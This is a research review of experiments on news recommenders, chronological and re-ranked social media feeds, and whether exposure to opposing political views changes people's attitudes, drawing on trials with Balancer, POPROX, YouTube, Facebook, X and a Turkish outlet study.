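A study of an extension like Balancer includes only people who find and install it. Munson and colleagues advertised it online and didn't pay participants, so they probably attracted the kind of people who would use such a tool in practice. Of those who gave their gender, 80% were men, and the average user leaned liberal. The conservatives who installed it read less agreeable news than the liberals did. The researchers suspect this is because many outlets that publicised Balancer have left-leaning audiences, so conservatives who heard about it there may already have been open to opposing views.

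Such tools do attract some people who need them. Most of Balancer's users visited mainly liberal sites, so they had an imbalance to correct. But they were unusual in wanting to know how balanced their reading was, and the heaviest far-right viewers on YouTube may not want to know.

The effects could also fade. Balancer's results cover four weeks, HearHere's three days and DiversiNews's ten minutes. A new browser icon attracts attention at first, but people may soon stop noticing it.

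A publisher could avoid self-selection by building one of these features into its own site, showing it to a random half of its readers and following both halves for several months. The test would then include people who would never install an extension, as well as readers with strong political views, who seemed to react badly in HearHere's trial even though they had agreed to take part.

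## Do readers take up the wider range they are offered?

In the few trials with real readers, people usually read more widely when a recommender offered them a wider selection. This is partly because people can only click what is on the page. If a newsletter contains five world stories instead of two, a reader will probably open more world stories even if she picks at random. It is harder to tell whether readers choose the added stories as readily as the ones they replaced.

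### A newsletter that balanced domestic and world news

Sun and colleagues tested their dual-calibration ranking on 120 American subscribers to the POPROX newsletter from 18 May to 22 June 2025. They randomly assigned 40 people to each of three groups. The first group's newsletter matched only each subscriber's past topics, while the second group's also matched the day's supply of domestic and world news. The third group's newsletter used the same ranking method as the second, but a language model rewrote some of the headlines.

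KL divergence from the supplied mix was about 97% lower for the second group's newsletters than for the first group's, and about 93% lower for the articles readers clicked. These percentages overstate the change, because KL divergence shrinks much faster than the imbalance itself. If the supply were half domestic and half world news, the first group's divergences of about 0.06 for newsletters and 0.10 for clicks would correspond to newsletters with 67% of one kind and clicks with 71%. The balanced ranking would have brought these shares down to about 53% and 56%.

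In both groups, the clicks were only slightly more lopsided than the newsletters. Subscribers didn't resist the added stories, but this result doesn't require any new interest in foreign affairs, since someone who clicked on headlines without regard to where the events took place would have done much the same. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what subscribers preferred from the limits of what they were offered.

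The trial also found no evidence that balancing the newsletter reduced clicks. The odds that a subscriber would click a given article were about 50% higher in the second group than in the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to confirm a rise of that size, so it could also have missed a fall in the odds of about a third.

Only 67 of the 120 participants clicked anything during the five weeks, and the analysis leaves out the other 53. If the balanced newsletter put some people off so much that they never clicked, they would not appear in the results. Clicking also declined during the trial, which the researchers attribute partly to the novelty of the service wearing off.

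The first group's reading also drifted towards the supplied mix, without any balancing. Sun and colleagues think people were following the news as it shifted between domestic and foreign events. Part of the drift may come from the measure, which pools all the newsletters so far and so becomes steadier as they accumulate. Either way, a trial of only a day or two might have overstated the benefit of the new ranking.

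Few readers object to world news as they might to a column from the other political side. Subscribers could also read more world news while keeping to their usual subjects. A reader who follows technology, for example, might have added stories about Chinese chipmakers to stories about American ones. Consistent with this, a subscriber's existing interest in a topic predicted clicks more strongly in the two balanced groups than in the first group.

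### Rewriting headlines to fit the reader

The rewritten headlines were meant to show subscribers why an unfamiliar story might interest them. The software rewrote headlines only for stories that the domestic-world balance had brought into the newsletter. If the story closely resembled something the subscriber had clicked before, the model, GPT-4o mini, mentioned the connection. For a reader who had clicked on a story about Google's antitrust troubles in Europe, it added that case to the headline of a report on Google's trial in the United States. If there was no close match, it tried to work in one of the subscriber's three favourite topics. For someone interested in technology, it presented a report on bright auroras on Jupiter as a story about advances in space imaging.

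Such connections can be absurd or offensive. During a pilot, the software linked the death of Virginia Giuffre to a change of leadership at 7-Eleven, presenting both as stories of "determination". The researchers then required a closer resemblance between articles before the model could mention an earlier one. This made the rewrites safer but rarer. Of the 5,362 articles in the third group's newsletters, 10% had a headline tied to an earlier article, 32% had one tied to a topic, and 58% kept the original headline.

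The third group's clicks were no more varied than the second group's, and the rewriting had no detectable effect on how much people clicked. But headlines tied to an earlier article had about 42% higher odds of a click than unchanged ones. For a subscriber with a 4% chance of clicking an ordinary article, that would raise the chance to about 5.6%.

This is the most promising result for rewriting, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison. The software used this method only when a story resembled something the subscriber had already clicked, so these stories may have been more appealing whatever their headlines. Sun and colleagues adjusted for each subscriber's interest in the topic, but someone who follows the Google case is probably more interested in it than in technology generally. A fairer test would rewrite the headlines of a random half of the stories that qualify for this method.

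Headlines tied to a favourite topic didn't raise clicks overall. They seemed to make people's existing interests matter more, which is little help to a designer who wants to widen them.

### A Swiss app that mixed political viewpoints

Politics is a harder test. In the 2022 trial of a Swiss news app, Heitz and colleagues gave participants articles from six German-language outlets for five weeks. They used each participant's answers to more than 20 questions to place them on two political scales, left to right and liberal to conservative. One group got articles from across the political spectrum, with slightly more from the middle. A second, "narrow" group got articles whose readers shared the participant's politics, and a third got the newest articles first.

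The final sample had 28 people in the diverse group, 35 in the narrow group and 88 in the chronological group. The researchers measured the distance between each person's political position and the average position of the articles that person read. It was 0.43 in the diverse group, 0.35 in the chronological group and 0.21 in the narrow group. People's reading therefore shifted in the direction of their recommendations, but narrowing the list changed what they read more than widening it did. This may be because a chronological list from six politically varied outlets was already quite mixed.

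The three groups used the app about equally and gave similar answers when asked how varied and impartial its news was and how well it fitted their own opinions. The diverse group apparently didn't notice that it was getting more news from the other side. The app hid each article's outlet, which probably helped, since nobody could skip an article because of its publisher.

The similar usage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept only people who had used the app for at least three hours or rated many articles. That left 151 of the 265 recruits. The diverse and narrow groups had each been assigned 20% of participants, or about 53 people, so roughly 25 were excluded from the diverse group and 18 from the narrow group. That difference could easily be chance, but the comparison would have left out anyone who gave up on the app because of the articles it selected.

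After the five weeks, people in the diverse group agreed more strongly that they could relate to political opinions different from their own. The effect was concentrated among conservatives, and the published estimates imply that it reversed among liberals. On a five-point scale, they imply a gain of about 1.4 points for the most conservative person possible, no effect for someone slightly to the liberal side of the middle, and a loss of about 1.1 points for the most liberal person. The estimates for the two extremes are unreliable because they come from a straight line fitted to so few people, but the results don't support the idea that the diverse list made everyone more tolerant.

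Heitz and colleagues measured tolerance with a single question, asked only at the end, so the groups may have differed from the start. They found no effect on political knowledge or participation. *It ain't easy*, a later one-off experiment with 715 people, varied how much a news selection included alternative voices and rousing language. It reports at best very small effects on tolerance, support for policies and political participation.

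### Feeding news to YouTube's recommender

Many people see hardly any news on the platforms they use, so a recommender could also widen the range of what they see by offering some. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tried this without YouTube's cooperation in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in the United States, who used a browser extension for four weeks in the winter of 2022–23.

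For one group, the extension played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes during the second and third weeks. YouTube counted these videos as part of the person's viewing history and adjusted its recommendations. The videos came from 39 outlets that Ad Fontes Media rated as reliable and not strongly partisan. A quarter came from left-leaning outlets, half from centrist outlets and a quarter from right-leaning outlets. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a button that led to YouTube's news section. The extension changed nothing for a control group.

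The main analysis covered 1,188 people who watched enough videos. The table shows the results for the 430 whose viewing history the extension altered.

| News as a share of all videos | Recommended | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, before the change | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Weeks 2 and 3, during it | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Week 4, after it ended | 19.0% | 8.7% |

News made up only 3.6% of what the control group watched during weeks 2 and 3. The altered history led people to watch about one more news video per day of YouTube use, and it didn't reduce their use of the site. The banner had no detectable effect on news viewing, and only 12.7% of the people who saw it clicked the button.

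This is strong evidence that changing what an algorithm offers can work better than urging people to choose differently. But recommendations can't fully explain the pattern. In the fourth week, YouTube recommended at least as much news as before, yet people watched only about half as much of it. Yu and colleagues suggest this was because, for most participants, the week fell around Christmas or New Year, when there is less news and people may want less of it. They also estimated that a rise of one percentage point in the news recommended on one day raised the news watched on the next by only 0.16 points. That estimate excludes same-day effects, but it is far too small to explain the jump in the table. The trial therefore doesn't show how much news people would go on watching if YouTube permanently recommended more.

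*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared this trial with a simulation in which language models stood in for users. Adding news to the simulated feeds raised the share of engagement that went to news by 6.6 or 11 percentage points, depending on how much was added. This agrees with the trial, which is encouraging for the simulation but adds little to the evidence from real people.

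The political slant of what people watched also moved towards the centre, although they still chose videos closer to their own views than the ones YouTube recommended. On a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers lean right, the average slant of news and political videos recommended to very conservative participants fell from 0.35 in the first week to 0.24 in the last. The average for the ones they watched fell from 0.59 to 0.46, about as much, so the gap between the two hardly closed. These are before-and-after figures, and fewer people were active in the last week, so some of the shift might have happened anyway.

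The extra news had no detectable effect on participants' political attitudes or on how accurately they judged true and false claims. Two weeks may have been too short for such effects to appear.

### Labels and prominent positions

In *Nudging towards news diversity* (2024), Mattis, Masur and colleagues set out the framework that the POPROX trial applied. They propose five nudges that a service could adapt to individual readers. Algorithmic nudges change which articles people are likely to see, while presentation nudges change how an article looks so that more people will choose it. The paper also discusses when a nudge might backfire and how open a service should be about using one.

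The framework's presentation nudges include three kinds of label. A popularity nudge relies on people's tendency to follow the crowd, a "model citizen" nudge appeals to what others think one should read, and a "self-actualisation" nudge appeals to the reader's own goals. In *Nudging News Readers*, Mattis, Groot Kormelink and colleagues (2024) tested all three on 580 Dutch speakers. Participants visited four versions of a news website and on each chose one of four articles, which covered current affairs, sport, finance and entertainment. On three versions, the current affairs article carried a different red ribbon, labelling it as "most read", as important to know about according to 85% of readers, or as a way to become a better-informed citizen.

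None of the labels had a statistically significant effect, although each raised the estimated odds of choosing the current affairs article by between 21% and 27%. If a quarter of people would have chosen it anyway, the labels would raise the share to just under 30%. That increase might be useful on a large site, but the experiment was too small to show that the labels caused it.

An article's position on the page mattered more. People were almost twice as likely to choose the top article as one lower down, even when the page had only four.

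Many participants barely noticed the ribbons, and only 13% could later identify the wording of all three. The "model citizen" label had a much larger effect among those who remembered it. This doesn't prove that a more visible label would work, because people who chose the current affairs article had more reason to notice and remember its ribbon. A bigger ribbon could also put people off. Mattis and colleagues interviewed 13 other people as they browsed the site, and one thought the ribbons looked like advertisements and distrusted them at once.

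Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025) later ran a more realistic test in *Nudges for news recommenders*, trying for seven days to interest users of a British news app in environmental news. When the app displayed these articles prominently and highlighted them, people selected them more often, spent longer reading them and remembered more of their content. This answers one objection to moving an article up the page, that people might click it out of habit and leave straight away. The experiment changed position and highlighting together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

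In *Nudging News Engagement* (2025), a dissertation covering both experiments, Mattis describes the effects as relatively small and varying from person to person. In a typical case, a reader was 1.5 times as likely to click on a nudged article. Mattis concludes that nudging has potential but is "by no means a silver bullet" for people who read little political or varied news.

Neither experiment tested whether people would choose articles that challenge their politics. People may need much less persuasion to choose current affairs over entertainment, or an environmental story over another.

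### Why people skip the added articles

Readers often pass over an article because it doesn't seem relevant to them. The people Mattis and colleagues interviewed said they chose articles mainly by personal interest and relevance, and headlines, teasers and pictures influenced them more consistently than labels did. One had already found a more interesting article and wouldn't change her mind because of a ribbon. Lack of relevance may also be why the YouTube banner failed. Before the trial, participants already agreed that following news and politics was important (4.05 out of 5 on average). Dana may likewise believe that citizens should understand the minimum wage and still prefer tonight's match report.

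The effort of reading is another possible reason, but the trials suggest that finding an article matters more than how easy it is to read. Moving environmental stories up the page worked in the British app, while simplifying their text with software had no significant effect. The simplification may have come too late, though, because a reader who expects an article to be difficult won't discover that it is easy without opening it.

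Some people also dislike having their views challenged. Reuver, Mattis and colleagues expect readers to differ in how much diversity they will accept, as readers did in the experiments with mixed collections of opinion pieces. In the YouTube trial, participants consistently picked videos closer to their own politics than the average recommendation. This is consistent with a dislike of being challenged, but, as in the research that Resnick and colleagues reviewed, participants may have been drawn to material they agreed with more than they disliked the other side.

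These explanations suggest different remedies. A headline that connects a story to something familiar could make it seem more relevant, and placing the story more prominently could make it easier to reach. Neither would do much to persuade a reader who recognises an opposing argument and doesn't want to hear it. Hiding the outlet's name may get that reader to open the article, but it also removes information that helps people judge what they read.

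Skipping also affects how researchers should test whether opposing views change people's minds. In many experiments, everyone in one group has to watch the same video. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* argues that researchers can learn little from such designs about services with many alternatives, because a video may have a different effect on people who would choose it than on people who would never have watched it.

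## Does seeing the other side change what people think?

In most experiments, news from the other political side changed people's opinions slightly or not at all. In a few, it made them dislike their opponents a little less. One well-known experiment on Twitter found that such news hardened Republicans' views, but researchers who have since looked for the same backlash have mostly not found it.

### Softening, backlash or neither

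Suppose Dana's newsletter starts to include columns against the minimum wage rise. She might read an argument she hadn't considered and become less sure of her position, or at least stop assuming that the other side doesn't care about poor people. The hope that this will happen rests partly on research suggesting that contact with members of another group weakens stereotypes about them. But Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* that those studies involved people dealing with each other directly. Reading a politician's posts may not have the same effect.

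Dana might instead argue with each column in her head and end up more certain than before. Psychologists explain this by motivated reasoning, in which people look for faults in whatever contradicts the beliefs they want to keep. Researchers call the result a backlash, backfire or boomerang effect. Some of the evidence for it came from experiments that corrected factual errors, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Bail and colleagues note that two later studies failed to reproduce those findings.

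It is also possible that Dana's view would hardly change. She may have held it for years, and a few columns are a small part of what she reads and hears about politics from friends, relatives, television and her newsletter.

### The backlash on Twitter

In October 2017, Bail and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side politically, though the researchers didn't tell participants this in advance. More than half of those invited from each party accepted.

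Participants gave their opinions on ten policy statements before and after the month, and the researchers averaged the answers on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't, which is about the same as each of them moving one point to the right on one of the ten questions. Democrats ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

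Bail and colleagues also report a much larger shift, of 0.60 points, for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the messages. The larger figure is weak evidence that closer attention causes a bigger backlash, because it follows largely from the method. The method in effect attributes the whole group's shift to the people who complied. Of the 316 Republicans in the group, 121, or 38%, answered some but not all of the questions correctly. Dividing the group's shift of 0.12 by 0.38 gives 0.31, the effect reported for them. Fewer people meet a stricter definition of compliance, so the estimate automatically grows. The figures for Democrats grow in the same way, from −0.02 to −0.14, although none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

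The cause of the backlash is unknown. The messages came from prominent people and organisations, who tend to be more polarised than ordinary voters, so Republicans may have been reacting against an elite. Bail and colleagues also couldn't rule out that a month of extra political messages from any side would have had the same effect. They had predicted that conservatives would be more prone to backlash than liberals because they place more value on certainty and tradition. But in the Swiss news-app trial, it was conservatives who became more open to other opinions.

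In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) created conditions that should have made a backlash especially likely. Over 12 days, they asked American liberals to read six political articles on the far-right site Breitbart and two similar sites, and conservatives to read six on Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. According to browsing records, participants spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each article, compared with 40 seconds on news pages in general.

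Casas and colleagues compared 505 of these readers with 279 people who were assigned no reading. The readers' views on five issues, including immigration and gun control, became no more extreme, and they disliked the other party no more than before, even if they had strong political identities. On some issues, readers became slightly more hostile towards people who disagreed with them, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They also found no robust effect on trust in institutions, support for free speech or personal well-being.

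This trial doesn't refute the Twitter result. It had fewer participants and mostly analysed the two parties together, so it could have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation among Republicans. Six articles may also be a weaker treatment than some 700 tweets. But if people normally responded to disagreement with a backlash, reading Breitbart and Mother Jones should have produced one. Casas and colleagues also cite three experiments by Guess and Coppock in which opposing information on contentious issues did not make people's opinions more extreme.

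### Changing the Facebook feed

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) reports a much larger trial that came closer to what a platform could do in practice. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users. At the end of a survey, Levy invited some of them to follow up to four liberal outlets, such as the New York Times and MSNBC, and others to follow up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal. Levy paid nobody to accept, but about half of those invited followed at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw, and they could ignore those posts.

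The offers also changed what people read outside Facebook. Over the next two weeks, the average slant of the two groups' visits to news sites differed by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. People visited the sites of outlets they had been offered, even outlets they disagreed with.

About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Levy measured the gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party. Being offered opposing outlets rather than agreeable ones narrowed this gap by 0.58 degrees on average, and by 0.96 degrees among people who followed outlets because of the offer. In the United States, the gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey samples are included, so a fall of 0.96 degrees would reverse roughly two to five years of the increase. Levy found no effect on political opinions.

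It is less certain that the opposing outlets reduced hostility, because agreeable outlets could have increased it in the other group. Comparisons with a control group suggest that the opposing outlets were responsible, but those comparisons are less reliable because people in the control group were more likely to complete the second survey. Facebook also showed people substantially fewer posts from opposing outlets than from agreeable ones, even though they had chosen to follow both, so Levy's figures reflect fairly limited exposure to opposing outlets.

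Casas and colleagues describe a smaller American trial in which Guess and others asked people to make Fox News or HuffPost their browser's homepage for a month, follow its Facebook page and subscribe to its newsletters. Guess's team found no polarising effect, but each group had only about 360 people, far too few to detect a change as small as the one Levy found.

Nyhan and colleagues instead reduced what people saw from their own side. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and Groups down the feeds of about half of the 23,377 participants. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Opposing sources replaced less than half of that difference, supplying 27.9% of what the treated group saw and 20.7% in the control group. Sources with no clear leaning replaced the rest.

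None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen as their main outcomes changed measurably. These included dislike of the other party, the extremity of people's views and belief in false claims. The researchers also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with very one-sided feeds, and found no effect in those either.

Nyhan and colleagues' result conflicts less with Levy's than it seems to. They were confident of ruling out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude, but Levy's effect on an overall index of hostility was only 0.06, even among people who followed an outlet. Nyhan's study could probably have detected a smaller change in hostility among its own participants, though, so limited precision may not fully explain why the results differ.

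A likelier explanation is that the treatment added very little political content. On average, treated participants saw about 16 more posts a day from opposing sources, out of roughly 255. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political, so this may have meant one extra political post a day from the other side. By contrast, Levy's participants followed news organisations, whose posts frequently mentioned politicians. Participants in the 2020 experiment also partly offset the change by reacting at a higher rate to the like-minded posts they still saw and at a lower rate to opposing ones.

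### A month of CNN, and seven months in Türkiye

Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested a far bigger change in media diet in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. In 2020, they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week, and quizzed them to check that they were paying attention, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). The experiment began with about 800 participants, who reported watching about 14 hours of Fox News a week, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Of these participants, 92% called themselves Republicans, and more than 300 were assigned to watch CNN.

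After a month, the people who had switched were more supportive of voting by mail and thought less of Donald Trump and other Republican politicians. They were also less likely to believe that Fox News would report it if Trump did something wrong. Their party identification and their views on race, climate change and policing didn't change, according to CJR.

Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the change to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as networks reporting information selectively, according to whether it helps their side. The viewers may have changed their minds more because CNN covered events that Fox News had largely left out than because its presenters argued well. This would matter to designers, since a tool that sets a liberal column beside a conservative one on the same event can't supply a story that the reader's usual outlet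 never ran.

Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) say in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* that the effects faded within two months and that dislike of the other party didn't fall. Their own experiment, in Türkiye in 2021 and 2022, is one of the few long trials from outside the United States. It lasted seven months and had 4,720 participants. The researchers asked most of the treated participants to follow an outlet from the other side on social media, sent them its headlines weekly through an app, and rewarded correct answers in monthly quizzes about its stories.

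Both sides became more moderate. Government supporters who followed an opposition outlet rated the ruling party 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share intending to vote for it fell by 6 percentage points. Government opponents who followed a pro-government outlet rated the party 0.19 points higher, and the share intending to vote for it rose by 5 percentage points. People kept reading the other side's outlets for at least a year after the rewards stopped, but only the pro-government outlets' effects on political attitudes lasted that long.

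The results depended heavily on when people were surveyed. After four months, people who followed pro-government outlets had a somewhat worse opinion of the ruling party than before, which looked like a backlash, but this had reversed by the end of the trial. Dislike of the other side's supporters fell at first, then returned to where it started. If the trial had ended after four months, its results would have suggested that opposing news reduces hostility and can provoke a backlash, but the full trial supports neither conclusion. The Twitter experiment lasted only one month, so its backlash might have been temporary too.

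Moderation also had a downside here. Among people with weaker partisan views, following a pro-government outlet reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations. The ruling party controls much of the mainstream press in Türkiye, and bringing its critics closer to its position isn't obviously good for democracy.

### Letting people choose the next video

Paying people to read opposing news shows how it affects those who read it, but a recommender can only suggest it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website that imitated YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same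 side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. People with clear views always started with a video they agreed with.

The balanced suggestions led liberals to choose conservative videos 6 percentage points more often on average, and conservatives to choose liberal ones 12 points more often. Opinions hardly differed between people shown balanced suggestions and people shown slanted ones. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum wage experiments, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted suggestions left conservatives 0.03 points more conservative than balanced ones did, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05 points.

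Each person made only four choices, so an increase of 6 to 12 points means about one extra opposing video watched for every two to four people. These experiments are therefore good evidence that slightly more one-sided suggestions don't radicalise most people in a single sitting, but much weaker evidence about whether a balanced feed would change anyone over a year.

The opening video, which participants could not choose, had a clearer effect. Moderates who began with a conservative video and then got slanted suggestions ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. When the later suggestions were balanced, the researchers could not detect a difference. Balanced suggestions may therefore be more useful for keeping an early video from shaping someone's views than for changing firmly held ones.

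In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on their opinions than sequences that didn't.

### How much does anything reduce hostility?

Even treatments designed to make people like their opponents have modest effects. In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments included correcting people's false beliefs about the other party, encouraging conversations with its supporters, and showing party leaders calling for civility. On average, they reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. In *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, Rovine compares this reduction with the 7% rise in partisan animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections.

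Changing a feed may reduce hostility about as much as a treatment aimed directly at hostility still does a week later. Rovine reports that three-quarters of the average 5.4-point improvement from such treatments disappeared within a week, which would leave about 1.4 points, and almost all of it had gone after two weeks. Levy found that the gap between people's ratings of the two parties was 0.96 degrees narrower two months after they followed the new outlets, though this scale differs slightly from Rovine's. The six-month trial by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, narrowed the same gap by a similar amount, about 1.5 degrees.

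A feed can repeat its treatment every day, but it is doubtful that repetition helps. Holliday and colleagues tested repeated treatments on more than 5,000 people and several treatments at once on another 3,500, and neither approach produced much larger or longer-lasting effects. In Türkiye, the fall in hostility disappeared while people were still receiving the headlines.

### Why the results differ

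Who delivers the message probably matters a lot. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* describes an experiment in which voters talked with a supporter of another party. Immediately afterwards, their sympathy for that party's supporters was 1.19 points higher on an 11-point scale than that of people still waiting for their conversation. That is equivalent to about 12 degrees on a feeling thermometer, more than twice the average in the Holliday review. The gain was smaller when the two people disagreed. A conversation takes far more effort than reading a headline, so a news app can't be expected to produce the same result, but comments from ordinary people on the other side might annoy readers less than posts from politicians.

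Tone may also matter. Partisans tend to think badly of outlets they rarely read. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala found in three experiments that neutral or nonpolitical stories from such an outlet made people less hostile to it. Partisan outlets publish plenty of these stories, so a recommender could introduce an unfamiliar outlet with a weather report or a plain account of a court ruling. That might make readers more willing to consider its other stories, but Dana wouldn't learn the case against the minimum wage rise from a weather report. Harsh material doesn't always cause a backlash, though, as the articles from Breitbart and Mother Jones showed.

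The amount of exposure varied widely. Fox News viewers could be paid to watch about 30 hours of CNN in a month, while the average session on the imitation YouTube lasted 23 minutes. Political views moderated most clearly in the CNN and Türkiye trials, which gave people opposing news for weeks or months. But the Twitter experiment also provided a lot of it and found a backlash, so more exposure doesn't guarantee moderation.

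Paying participants makes these studies harder to compare, because it gets people to take in material they would otherwise skip. Making people read or watch something seems able to increase its effects in either direction. Casas and colleagues cite an experiment by Levendusky in which people watched clips from the other side's cable channel, and those who already had strong attitudes became more extreme. A news service can't pay Dana $15 an hour to read columns she dislikes, so Levy's trial, in which participants could ignore every post, is a better guide to what it could achieve. That trial produced neither a backlash nor a change of opinion.

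Some of the studies disagree only because they measured different things. Bail and colleagues mainly measured policy opinions, so the backlash they found doesn't contradict Levy's finding that people disliked their opponents less. Opinions about particular politicians and current events also seem easier to change than views on race or climate change, which people may have held for decades. It is easier still to inform people. Almost 90% of participants in the fourth YouTube experiment said the videos had taught them something new, on subjects from automation to the effect of wages on businesses, yet the side the videos took made only a modest difference to moderates' opinions. Dana could likewise learn more from a column against the rise about what it would cost a small restaurant, and still support the rise.

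## What happens when a social media feed is put in time order or re-ranked?

The simplest way to stop an algorithm from narrowing a feed is to switch it off and show posts from the accounts people follow, newest first, regardless of what they have clicked before. In large experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter), switching to this chronological feed changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Other researchers have kept an algorithm but changed its goal, for example to favour posts that appeal to both political sides or to rank hostile posts lower. These feeds slightly reduced hostility between the parties.

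### Turning Facebook's algorithm off

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested chronological feeds with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 American election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October to December, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A randomly chosen group got a chronological feed, and the rest kept their usual one.

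People found the chronological feed less absorbing, and volunteers who were given it spent about a fifth less time a day on it than others spent on the algorithmic feed. The volunteers were heavy users to begin with. Those who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time a day than the average active American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Iyer notes that some people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

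The table shows how Facebook feeds differed. The chronological figures in the last three rows are calculated from the percentage changes reported by the NYU centre.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Usual algorithm | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
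| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |

People with the chronological feed saw less from their own political side and slightly less from the other. They saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Its content was more civil but less reliable, so it's hard to call the feed better or worse overall.

The comparison may also be biased against the chronological feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues didn't account for them. If those changes worked, the usual feed showed fewer of these claims than normal for part of the trial.

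A chronological feed works poorly on Facebook because people join Groups and follow Pages assuming that an algorithm will hide most of the posts. A feed in time order also doesn't limit how much people see from accounts that post constantly. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* recalls a bug that showed people every post made to any Page they followed.

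After three months, the two groups didn't differ measurably in their views on issues, political knowledge, political participation or affective polarization, which is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Three months may have been too short to change these. Participants' friends also kept the usual feed, so an algorithm still influenced which posts those friends saw and shared.

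### Turning X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the switch in both directions. X let users choose between "For you", which an algorithm selects and orders, and "Following", which is chronological. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the 4,965 who finished had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

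Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of the people assigned to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those kept on the chronological one. The algorithmic group was also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and gave higher priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, opinions shifted right by 0.12 standard deviations.

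Turning the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. The estimated change on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, even though this test had three times as many participants as the test of turning the algorithm on. Neither turning it on nor turning it off affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization.

### Why switching it off didn't undo the effect

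The most likely explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discovered through the algorithm. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. It showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did (27% instead of 21%) and more conservative posts (17% instead of 15%). Some people who had just switched to it began following conservative activists. Those activists' posts would then appear in the chronological feed too, because it shows posts from the accounts a person follows.

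Suppose Dana follows 100 accounts, turns the algorithm on and follows ten more that it suggests. When she turns it off, she gets no further suggestions but still sees posts from those ten. Someone who has used the algorithm for years will follow many accounts it suggested, so the algorithm still influences their chronological feed. This could help explain the Facebook result too.

Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at what each participant's chronological feed contained, or would have contained, at the end of the trial. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to these feeds.

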